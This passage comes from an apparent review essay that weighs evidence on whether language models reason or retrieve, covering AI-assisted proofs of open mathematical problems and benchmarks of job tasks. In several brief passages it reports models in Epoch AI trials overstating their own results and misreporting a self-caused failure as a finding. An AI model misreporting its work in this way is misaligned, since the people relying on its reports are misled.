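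Kambhampati suggests that written steps act like an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more probable. He told Quanta that they resemble mumbling to jog your memory. The comparison suits the factual questions on which reasoning helped models recall names and dates. It is less helpful for mathematics, because correct intermediate results also make the right answer more probable, so calling the steps a prompt addition doesn't distinguish recall from calculation.

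The chain of thought OpenAI released for its model's solution to the unit distance problem is a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another model. Bubeck told Quanta that anyone who wants to know how the model solved the problem can look at its chain of thought, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw text private. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the experiments on the models for which the answer matters most.

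The dispute affects trust more directly than it affects ability. A model could calculate soundly and still give a misleading account of how it did so, as people sometimes do. But in a study by Kambhampati and colleagues, people who saw a model's reasoning or a summary of it were more likely to accept its answer, even when the answer was wrong.

### What has driven recent progress

Reinforcement learning and longer thinking make it hard to attribute recent abilities to larger models. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that recent gains in capability have been dominated by algorithmic progress, which means getting more out of the same computation, for example through better training methods or model designs. The statement is significant because Kaplan was the first author of the 2020 scaling paper, though outsiders mostly can't see the training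 figures behind it.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. For example, QwQ outperforms a Qwen model of the same size, and GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly equal pretraining losses. Tillman thinks the faster progress that Epoch AI measured from 2024 likely came from test-time scaling, mainly through long chains of thought learned by reinforcement learning. Comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 model therefore mostly doesn't test the effect of size.

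Size still matters because reinforcement learning depends on how often the model succeeds before that training starts. If a larger pretraining run raises the success rate on a hard problem from 0.1% to 5%, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a success rises from under 1% to 34%, and a problem that was almost useless for training becomes useful. Some of the progress that looks algorithmic may therefore have needed a strong enough pretrained model.

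## Results on problems nobody had solved

If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't be in a model's training data, so open problems avoid most of the contamination that makes ordinary tests hard to interpret. Nobody chose these problems for being hard for AI, whereas ARC-AGI's designers choose their puzzles that way. But the methods that solve an open problem may well be in the data, so success is better evidence that a model didn't retrieve a stored answer than that it didn't apply a stored method.

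How hard people have tried to solve a problem also matters. People who know all the standard templates have already failed to solve the famous open problems, but an obscure one may be open only because no expert has spent a week on it, and a standard template might be enough to solve it.

### Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists about 1,200 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 found published papers that already solved 10 of the problems listed there as open, and Bloom hadn't known about those papers. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which Bloom called "a dramatic misrepresentation". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that the mathematician Mark Sellke had described the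 problems more carefully, as "listed as open".

Weil deleted the post. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had simply taken its answers from the internet. The retrieval view was correct for these ten problems, though finding forgotten papers is useful.

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price made a similar mistake that Christmas when they announced that a model had solved Problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), on 4 January they used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. This time nobody could find an earlier proof. They had noticed that the model made little progress if they told it the answer was unknown, so they made problems sound easier than they were. Some of the model's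 earlier failures may therefore have been due more to the prompt than to its ability.

Success rates were still low. In January a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. The team solved four and found existing solutions to nine more, so it retrieved about twice as many solutions as it discovered. In May another DeepMind team's agent solved 9 of 353 problems, or 2.5%. Most of these problems were obscure, and a sceptic could reasonably suspect that many needed only a known method applied patiently.

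The unit distance problem asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among $n$ points on a flat surface. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than $n$, and mathematicians generally believed him. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the only interesting result that AI had so far produced autonomously.

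The training data included algebraic number theory but not its connection to unit distances. It would also have pushed a model toward the wrong answer, because most of what people had written about the unit distance conjecture assumed it was true. Within weeks mathematicians had improved the result, and four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture.

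Quanta Magazine describes an even clearer case, in which an AI system found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said couldn't exist. Mathematicians now think the paper is wrong, so a model that relied on the literature would have given the wrong answer.

### Navier–Stokes and where the method came from

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex then spirals inward, getting longer, thinner and faster, while its energy stays finite. This is hard to achieve because several terms in the equations must become enormous yet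 cancel precisely enough to keep the outside force smooth.

About 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes proof and found it 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. Willison estimated that OpenAI's whole effort, which included other problems, would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At those prices, the Navier–Stokes part would cost about $6.5 million.

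OpenAI's staff steered the work. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, which could read a stored copy of the internet. When about 100 agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out friction, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They also used another AI system to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. By OpenAI's account, the staff supplied direction but not mathematics, because these later prompts drew on the agents' own results.

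The origin of the approach is in dispute. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method they called forcing, which uses the outside force to make the equations break down. Scientific American reports that most experts had considered this term unimportant and usually left it out. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up the method about a year before OpenAI's announcement, with help from language models, and by 15 August had used it to prove breakdown for the Euler equations. *Finite-time blowup*, a post on the mathematician's blog Quomodocumque, describes an approach inspired by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, with "plenty of LLM iteration" to get the details right. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, on his blog What's new, that people now widely expected the same to be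 possible for Navier–Stokes.

Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI says it began its effort because of a rumour that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. It also points out that the proofs differ a lot and that its own Euler result needs no outside force. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) presents the central question as whether researchers can safely use the labs' tools on unpublished discoveries.

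The dispute matters more for credit than for whether models can reason. Even if the agents got the idea of forcing from published papers, as they easily could have, Buckmaster and Alpöge had no Navier–Stokes proof in August for anyone to copy. The equations include friction, which tends to smooth out the kind of motion the proof needs. The rumour probably helped, however, because somebody who knows that a problem can be solved, and roughly when others solved it, will search harder.

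### Old tools in new proofs

Proofs that specialists have had time to examine closely are the best place to separate invention from adaptation. One such proof concerns two standard problems in computer science. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero, and a clever method does this in about $n^2$ steps. The second, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of $n$ points, and the textbook method takes about $n^3$ steps. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) explains that researchers widely believed nobody could lower either exponent, and that the difficulty of 15 to 20 other problems depended on each.

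In October 2026 an internal Anthropic model refuted the beliefs that 3SUM cannot be solved in truly subquadratic time and that APSP cannot be solved in truly subcubic time. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) gives running times of $n^{1.9992}$ and $n^{2.9995}$, after Williams and a co-author simplified and strengthened the model's proof. For a list of a billion numbers, the saving on 3SUM would be under 2%, ignoring constant factors. Nobody will use the algorithm, but the result matters because it shows that the supposed limits do not exist.

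Most of the proof's parts are old. Earlier researchers had shown that both problems reduce to finding triangles in a certain kind of network, and that multiplying tables of numbers is a way to find them. The proof starts from Coppersmith's method for multiplying long, thin tables, which uses an identity due to Schönhage.

The new step is to calculate only some of the entries in the product. The algorithm drops every operation that the wanted entries don't need, and the proof shows that few operations are left. Suppose one table has $N$ rows of 100 numbers, the other has 100 rows of $N$ numbers, and you want a tenth of the $N^2$ entries in their product. Calculating those entries one at a time takes about $10N^2$ multiplications, and just writing out the full product takes $N^2$ steps. The new method takes about $0.75N^2$, again ignoring constant factors. (It applies only when $N$ is astronomically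 large.)

This result recombines existing ideas and is easy to describe afterwards. But every expert in the field had access to those ideas, and the experts believed the conclusion was false.

The proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture, also uses old tools. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the rows of a two-by-two table are $a, b$ and $c, d$, its determinant is $ad - bc$ and its permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger tables, both combine one product for each way of picking a single entry from every row and column, but the permanent adds all the products while the determinant subtracts half of them. Those subtractions make the determinant quick to calculate. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no similarly quick sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

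On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of the conjecture, about four hours apart. Anthropic's shows that for a table with $n$ rows, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

$$2^{c(\log_2 n)^{4/3}} = n^{\,c(\log_2 n)^{1/3}}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The exponent on the right keeps growing with $n$, so the number of operations eventually overtakes $n^2$, $n^{100}$ and every other fixed power.

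In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases with a variant of an existing tool, Strassen's asymptotic spectrum. A standard argument about the rank of a table settles one case, and diagonalisation settles the other by constructing something that must differ from every item on a list. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls diagonalisation "the oldest trick in the book". He was impressed instead by the compression step before it in both companies' proofs.

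The proofs also do not use Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme designed to attack this kind of question. A model that followed the literature would have been more likely to start there. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, the journalist 张 (2026) cites Tom Gur of Cambridge, who considers the advance far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. So specialists can recognise most of the tools in a proof and still consider the way it uses them beyond what mathematicians could do before.

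OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, fits the recombination view best. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), OpenAI's needed none. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, some of whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

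OpenAI released that proof on 6 October together with solutions to several hundred other problems. At least one of these, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, looks less like a synthesis. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the proof uses a completely new and bizarre code, meaning a way of writing information with built-in redundancy. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She complained that much of the text was unclear and made no sense, and compared it to the writing of someone on psychedelics. A computer-checked version of the proof confirms that the theorem is true, but a day after the release nobody could say where the new idea had come from.

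### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the new proofs reveals less than the others about how models work. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. In August Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove it. The model failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it proved a related result, that at least 67.2% of the zeros obey the hypothesis. The previous lower bound was 41.6%. The attempt went through 650 ideas that didn't work. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the mathematician James Maynard said he saw "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis itself.

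Three months later Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a more general version. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account of the work. He began in a simpler setting, then steered the work towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end of the proof. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean and that the organisations behind Lean had checked it by the next day.

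Nobody has a version of the proof that people can read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The theorem is certain, and no stored proof existed to retrieve. But until someone understands the code, it can't be used to argue about whether models only recombine known methods or do more. The proof is also a joint achievement, and it is hard to tell from Alpöge's description how much of the direction a model could have supplied.

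### The problems that models didn't solve

Famous proofs are a selected sample of successes. Fortnow's *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) counts 372 major open problems solved in OpenAI's October release, but says these were under 10% of the problems OpenAI had tried. There is a more complete record for AlphaEvolve, an earlier Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to propose programs and an automatic score to choose among them. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of 67 problems, matched it on 36, and fell short on the rest.

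A failure rate above 90% is no evidence against reasoning when everyone else had also failed to solve the problems. Researchers could still learn from the failures by comparing them with the successes. If models can only recombine published methods, they should fail mainly on problems for which no suitable method has been published. If they fail just as often when a suitable method exists, something else is limiting them.

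FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems from the research group Epoch AI, avoids the selection effect because every model attempts every problem. The problems' writers know the answers but haven't published them. When the hardest group, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The revision makes the two scores slightly less comparable, but it can't explain such a large rise.

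This result is better evidence of reliability than any single theorem, but weaker evidence of invention. The writers could solve the problems themselves, so existing methods are enough for all of them. The result is therefore consistent with the view that models just have an excellent command of known mathematics.

Publicly available models can also find something new, without thousands of agents. Aaronson also describes a fast method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades. The method's human authors say that GPT-6.2 Astra, a public model, generated the main ideas with minimal intellectual help from them. They then checked and simplified the proof.

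### Invention without a cheap check

Models have done much worse at inventing methods for AI research, where testing an idea means training a model. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to improve on a standard training method. People had recently found a better one, which the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

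In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from human researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

These experiments don't quite support the conclusion that models can invent only where a computer can check their work. Epoch's task had a measurable result, so a check was available, but it was slow and expensive, whereas an agent working on a proof can test a step by thinking about it. Epoch's models also had thousands of dollars for experiments, while OpenAI put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in the millions. OpenAI's proof came from a newer internal model, which it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

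Epoch also tried two newer models that already had the human method. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so part of the difficulty lay in putting the method into practice, and the 15% and 2% figures don't measure inventiveness alone. Two questions are very few for judging open-ended research, though two rejections out of two are not encouraging.

Automatic checking can supply rewards during training, as in reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. It can also guide a search, as in AlphaEvolve, or confirm a finished result. In OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes, the agents completed the proof before Astra translated it into Lean, so formal checking seems to have confirmed the proof rather than guided the agents to it. Nine mathematicians vouched for the unit distance result in a companion paper. Price had no formal checker while he searched, and got useful proofs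 by asking a fresh copy of the chatbot to criticise the previous copy's answer.

Models can find proofs without a computer checking each step as they go. But they may have learned to do this from training that depended on automatic checks, and labs don't publish enough about that training for outsiders to tell.

The final check matters most to the people who have to use the results. If a system fails on nine problems in ten and can't tell when it has failed, someone has to find the one good proof among ten. This is easy when Lean can check the proofs. When Lean isn't used, Bloom sees people posting papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI system wrote and checked and that no human has read or will read. In most fields outside mathematics, no result can be checked the way Lean checks a proof, which is a good reason to doubt that progress there will be as fast.

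### How much the models invented

The simplest version of the retrieval view can't explain these results, because the answers weren't in the training data, and in several cases the data contained the opposite answer. The version in which models fill in stored templates explains the results on famous problems hardly any better, because specialists would have tried any template that obviously fitted. A sceptic can reply that the right template existed and nobody had noticed that it applied, but finding out which of thousands of methods applies, and how to adapt it, is most of what mathematicians mean by solving a problem.

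The claim that models only recombine known methods is much stronger. It describes the 3SUM and quasi-Riemann proofs well, and a good part of the VP ≠ VNP proof. But sceptics who use it to argue that models don't reason are abandoning their earlier position. Chollet distinguished running a stored program from building a new one out of known parts, and these proofs are new programs built out of known parts. He did allow that a language model could build such programs as part of a search process, and 10,000 agents exchanging messages are surely a search process.

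A stricter standard that counted only new concepts as reasoning would also exclude most human work, including most papers in good journals. Buckmaster and Alpöge built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and nobody thinks less of their work for it. Gowers didn't require a new branch of mathematics to recommend the unit distance paper.

A few people have posed questions that occupied mathematicians for decades, and it is fair to ask whether models can. Riemann noticed in 1859 that the zeros of a particular function might govern the distribution of the primes. Valiant defined the complexity classes VP and VNP and saw that comparing them would be worthwhile. In every result described here, people had posed the question and defined the concepts used to state it. A list of solved problems can't test whether a model can pose such a question, and nobody will know for a while, because a question takes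 time to prove fruitful.

Some of the proofs may turn out to contain new concepts. One candidate is the strange code in the Unique Games proof. Another is OpenAI's proof from November that the number of steps needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices grows as about $n^{2.25}$ and no more slowly. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving any such limit above $n^2$ to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Bill Gasarch admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he hadn't considered that someone might prove the exponent 2.25 optimal. He compares this to trisecting an angle with ruler and compass. For centuries people were sure that was impossible but had no idea what a proof would look like.

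Scaling's contribution is harder to determine. OpenAI credits a new model that was still in training, further training during the effort, and thousands of agents working at once, but it hasn't published the model's size. Anthropic's models went from failing at the Riemann hypothesis to helping prove it in about three months, but Alpöge guided the second attempt. The proofs are strong evidence that systems built on large language models can reason, but they don't show how much was due to a larger pretraining run, more reinforcement learning, more test-time compute or an expert mathematician's guidance.

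## How models do on the tasks of real jobs

Most paid work falls somewhere between open problems and exact copies of old ones. An accountant who closes a company's books follows a known procedure, but each company's records have their own gaps and oddities. Across different tests of language models on such work, success rates for systems from the same year range from about 70% to under 3%, probably because the tests differ so much in how much of a job they include.

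### The MIT study

The broadest test comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks that make up each occupation. GPT-4 identified 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks as ones where a language model might cut a worker's time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote specific cases of each of these tasks, about 150 words long and containing everything needed to answer in text. The results so far cover 12,078 cases from 6,648 tasks.

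The researchers asked 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 for answers of no more than 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation each rated five answers to a case on a scale of 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without edits. The researchers replaced about 43% of the ratings they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks, and ended up with 60,845 ratings.

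Of these ratings, 60% were at least 7, 50% put the answer at or above the quality of an average worker, and 27% put it above. Success ranged from 50% on legal tasks to 69% on the written side of installation, maintenance and repair. It fell only slowly as tasks got longer:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.02 - 0.27\log_{10}T$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success and $T$ is the raters' estimate of how many minutes the task would take a person. The left side is the log-odds of success. The formula gives a 68% chance of success for a 10-minute task, 62% for a 100-minute task and 55% for a 1,000-minute task (about 17 hours).

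On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025, a gain of about 0.36 a year in log-odds. If this trend continues, models will succeed on 88–97% of the survey's tasks by 2030, depending on task length, or 85–96% if the work must match an average worker's quality. Mertens and colleagues regard this projection as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. It covers only tasks like those in the survey, which GPT-4 selected as ones a language model could help with.

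### Larger models and newer models

Most important for the dispute over scaling, larger models had their greatest advantage on short tasks, whereas newer models improved by about the same amount at every task length. Each tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.32 for models with more than 100 billion parameters and by 0.23 for smaller models. The slopes were almost the same for leading models from 2025 (0.28) and those from 2023 and 2024 (0.27). Both patterns held when the researchers accounted for size and release date together.

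If short tasks depend more on recall and long ones on combining many pieces, this fits the evidence that larger models mainly store more facts and templates. Mertens and colleagues suggest that models may need extra training, such as reinforcement learning, to combine the parts of a long task. Newer models have had more of that training, but they also have better data and often reason for longer, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these changes.

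The larger models' lead over smaller ones also shrinks only modestly as tasks get longer. It falls by 0.18 in log-odds between a ten-minute task and a 17-hour one, which is about 4 percentage points when success is near 60%. The researchers presumably also had to estimate the undisclosed sizes of some models.

A bigger problem is that long tasks aren't necessarily unfamiliar ones. A standard safety manual may take a person 20 hours to write even though it consists almost entirely of stored templates. A question that takes five minutes may need a new idea. Laber and colleagues found that larger models could handle much longer lists of additions, which seems to contradict the MIT result, but in those problems one mistake made the whole answer wrong, so small gains in reliability added up over a long list. In the MIT study, models wrote no more than about 700 words, even for tasks that would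 take a person a week.

### Why METR's success curve is steeper

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also relates success to the time a task takes people, but it finds that success falls much more sharply as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, runs each model six times on each task, and fits a curve like the one in the MIT study.

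Mertens and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 1.08 in METR's data, four times as much as in their own data from MIT. Suppose a model succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks. With METR's slope, it would succeed on 75% of 12-minute tasks and 25% of 20-hour tasks. With the MIT slope, the figures would be 57% and 43%. When the slope is steep, a better model can go quickly from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them, which is the "crashing wave" of the study's title. Success rises more gradually, and at every length, like a tide, when the slope is shallow.

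Mertens and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the gap between the METR and MIT slopes. METR includes tasks that take people only seconds, but leaving out the shortest changed its slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Raters may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the MIT curve, but their typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the gap. Subject matter doesn't explain it either, because the slope for computing and mathematics jobs in the MIT study was only −0.29.

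The more likely reason is how the tasks were built and scored. METR's tasks usually have to end in something that works, so a mistake in the second hour can ruin the tenth. Mertens and colleagues express this with a simple model in which a task of length $T$ has

$$N = N_0T^{\gamma}$$

steps that each depend on the ones before. Success falls faster with length when $\gamma$ is larger. If METR's tasks need ten times as many dependent steps when they take ten times as long, the MIT slope implies only about 1.8 times as many for the MIT tasks (assuming that models vary equally in how far they get before a fatal mistake). The rest of the extra time might go on reading, gathering information or writing up.

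The MIT researchers probably excluded most long, multi-step work by requiring every case to fit in a short prompt and every answer in 700 words. Raters also judged the text without using it, so they could miss problems that only appear in practice. For example, someone reading a professional-looking plan for moving a warehouse cannot tell that it will fail in the third week.

The flat curve also makes progress seem faster. In the MIT study, the length of tasks that models can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. With METR's slope, the same yearly gain in success rate would double that length about every 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

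### The latest time horizons

METR is starting to run out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. But the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

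The growth rate of models' time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR found that the horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the trend to allow for uncertainty in the time humans take on the tasks, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in those human times, though, could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. Also, increasing task length by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for models between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

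In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models remained weaker on work that needs judgement (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

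Work inside AI companies gives much shorter horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares company data with an extrapolation of METR's trend, which put the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies company figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

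These ratios exaggerate how wrong METR's measurements were, because the 26.7-hour figure is an estimate based on a general index of model capability. Some real requests may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If nobody could do a tenth of the requests, a model would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Still, the short horizons are consistent with the MIT study, in which even the best models never reached 80% success on tasks longer than about five minutes.

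### Whole projects and finished documents

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents the original client briefs for complete freelance jobs and compares their work with what a paid professional delivered. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, developed it with the Center for AI Safety, and they published it in October 2025. A panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the work, according to *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025). The best agent at the time, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects and earned $1,720, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%.

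These scores are more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do. They are more useful for comparison with the MIT study, whose newest models date from August 2025. In the same few months, the best models wrote acceptable answers to most self-contained questions about work, while the best agent failed 39 out of 40 whole projects. The projects included game development and product design, which means much of the difference comes from handling files, images and software. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failed submissions weren't up to professional standards and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos or empty folders. An empty folder is a basic failure, and we can't tell from it whether the agent could have worked out what to put there.

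OpenAI's GDPval test falls between these two. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its tasks, which come from 44 occupations, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. In one task, the model is a police firearms coordinator and must write the chief a formal report on buying new rifles. Models often have to use reference files and produce a finished spreadsheet or slide deck, so GDPval is closer to real work than a written question is. But it covers under 5% of US occupations, and *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that GDPval's questions cost more than $500,000 to produce.

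Wan and colleagues built a far cheaper set of tests, in which one language model writes work questions and another judges the answers. The results predicted models' GDPval scores in different occupations better than general capability tests did. This suggests that models that answer ordinary questions about a job well also tend to produce good documents for it. It doesn't show whether they do so by reasoning or from stored examples.

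### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI tested whether models can do its own staff's jobs. In Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*, six models attempted tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that there were 11 tasks and that the verdict was "not yet".

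Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

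No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses them. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops each task once models can do it, models will always fail the ones that remain. The standard is also strict, since a score of 82% counts as a failure. That makes sense if nobody will check the work, but a draft that meets 82% of the requirements can save an employee a lot of time. If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's best result rose by 17 points in about a month.

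### What the failures reveal

Missing knowledge seems to explain few of the recent failures. In Epoch's October trial, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities. Astra must have had plenty of text about token limits in its training data, but it still failed to recognize that its own set-up was at fault. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, similarly says that the best models' remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe.

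Missing context matters more, because much of what a worker knows in a real job comes from earlier conversations or familiarity with the company's code. METR notes that its two-hour tasks take that long for a new hire or a freelancer, and that someone who already knows the project might need much less time. A 150-word case, as in the MIT study, supplies whatever the answer needs, so the model doesn't have to find it. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *AI Exposure Scores* that treating a job as a list of tasks leaves out unwritten knowledge, trust and the work that connects one task to the next. A model that fails for lack of context may reason well, since a talented new employee would have the same trouble in the first week.

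But supplying context doesn't always help. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, and the model still produced a cluttered graph where a designer had made a simple one. In the November trial, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The retrieval view predicts that models will reuse existing ideas. The other faults look like weak judgement, which could also explain why METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models get less practice at judgement because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer.

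METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that unreliability explains only part of the remaining failures, even though longer work offers more chances to slip. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the others. If every attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts per task would have produced mixed results on about 97% of tasks. So most of GPT-5's failures depended on the task. Some tasks may have lacked a familiar template, but others may just have been harder than their length suggests, and METR's figures don't separate these possibilities.

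### Familiar work and high scores

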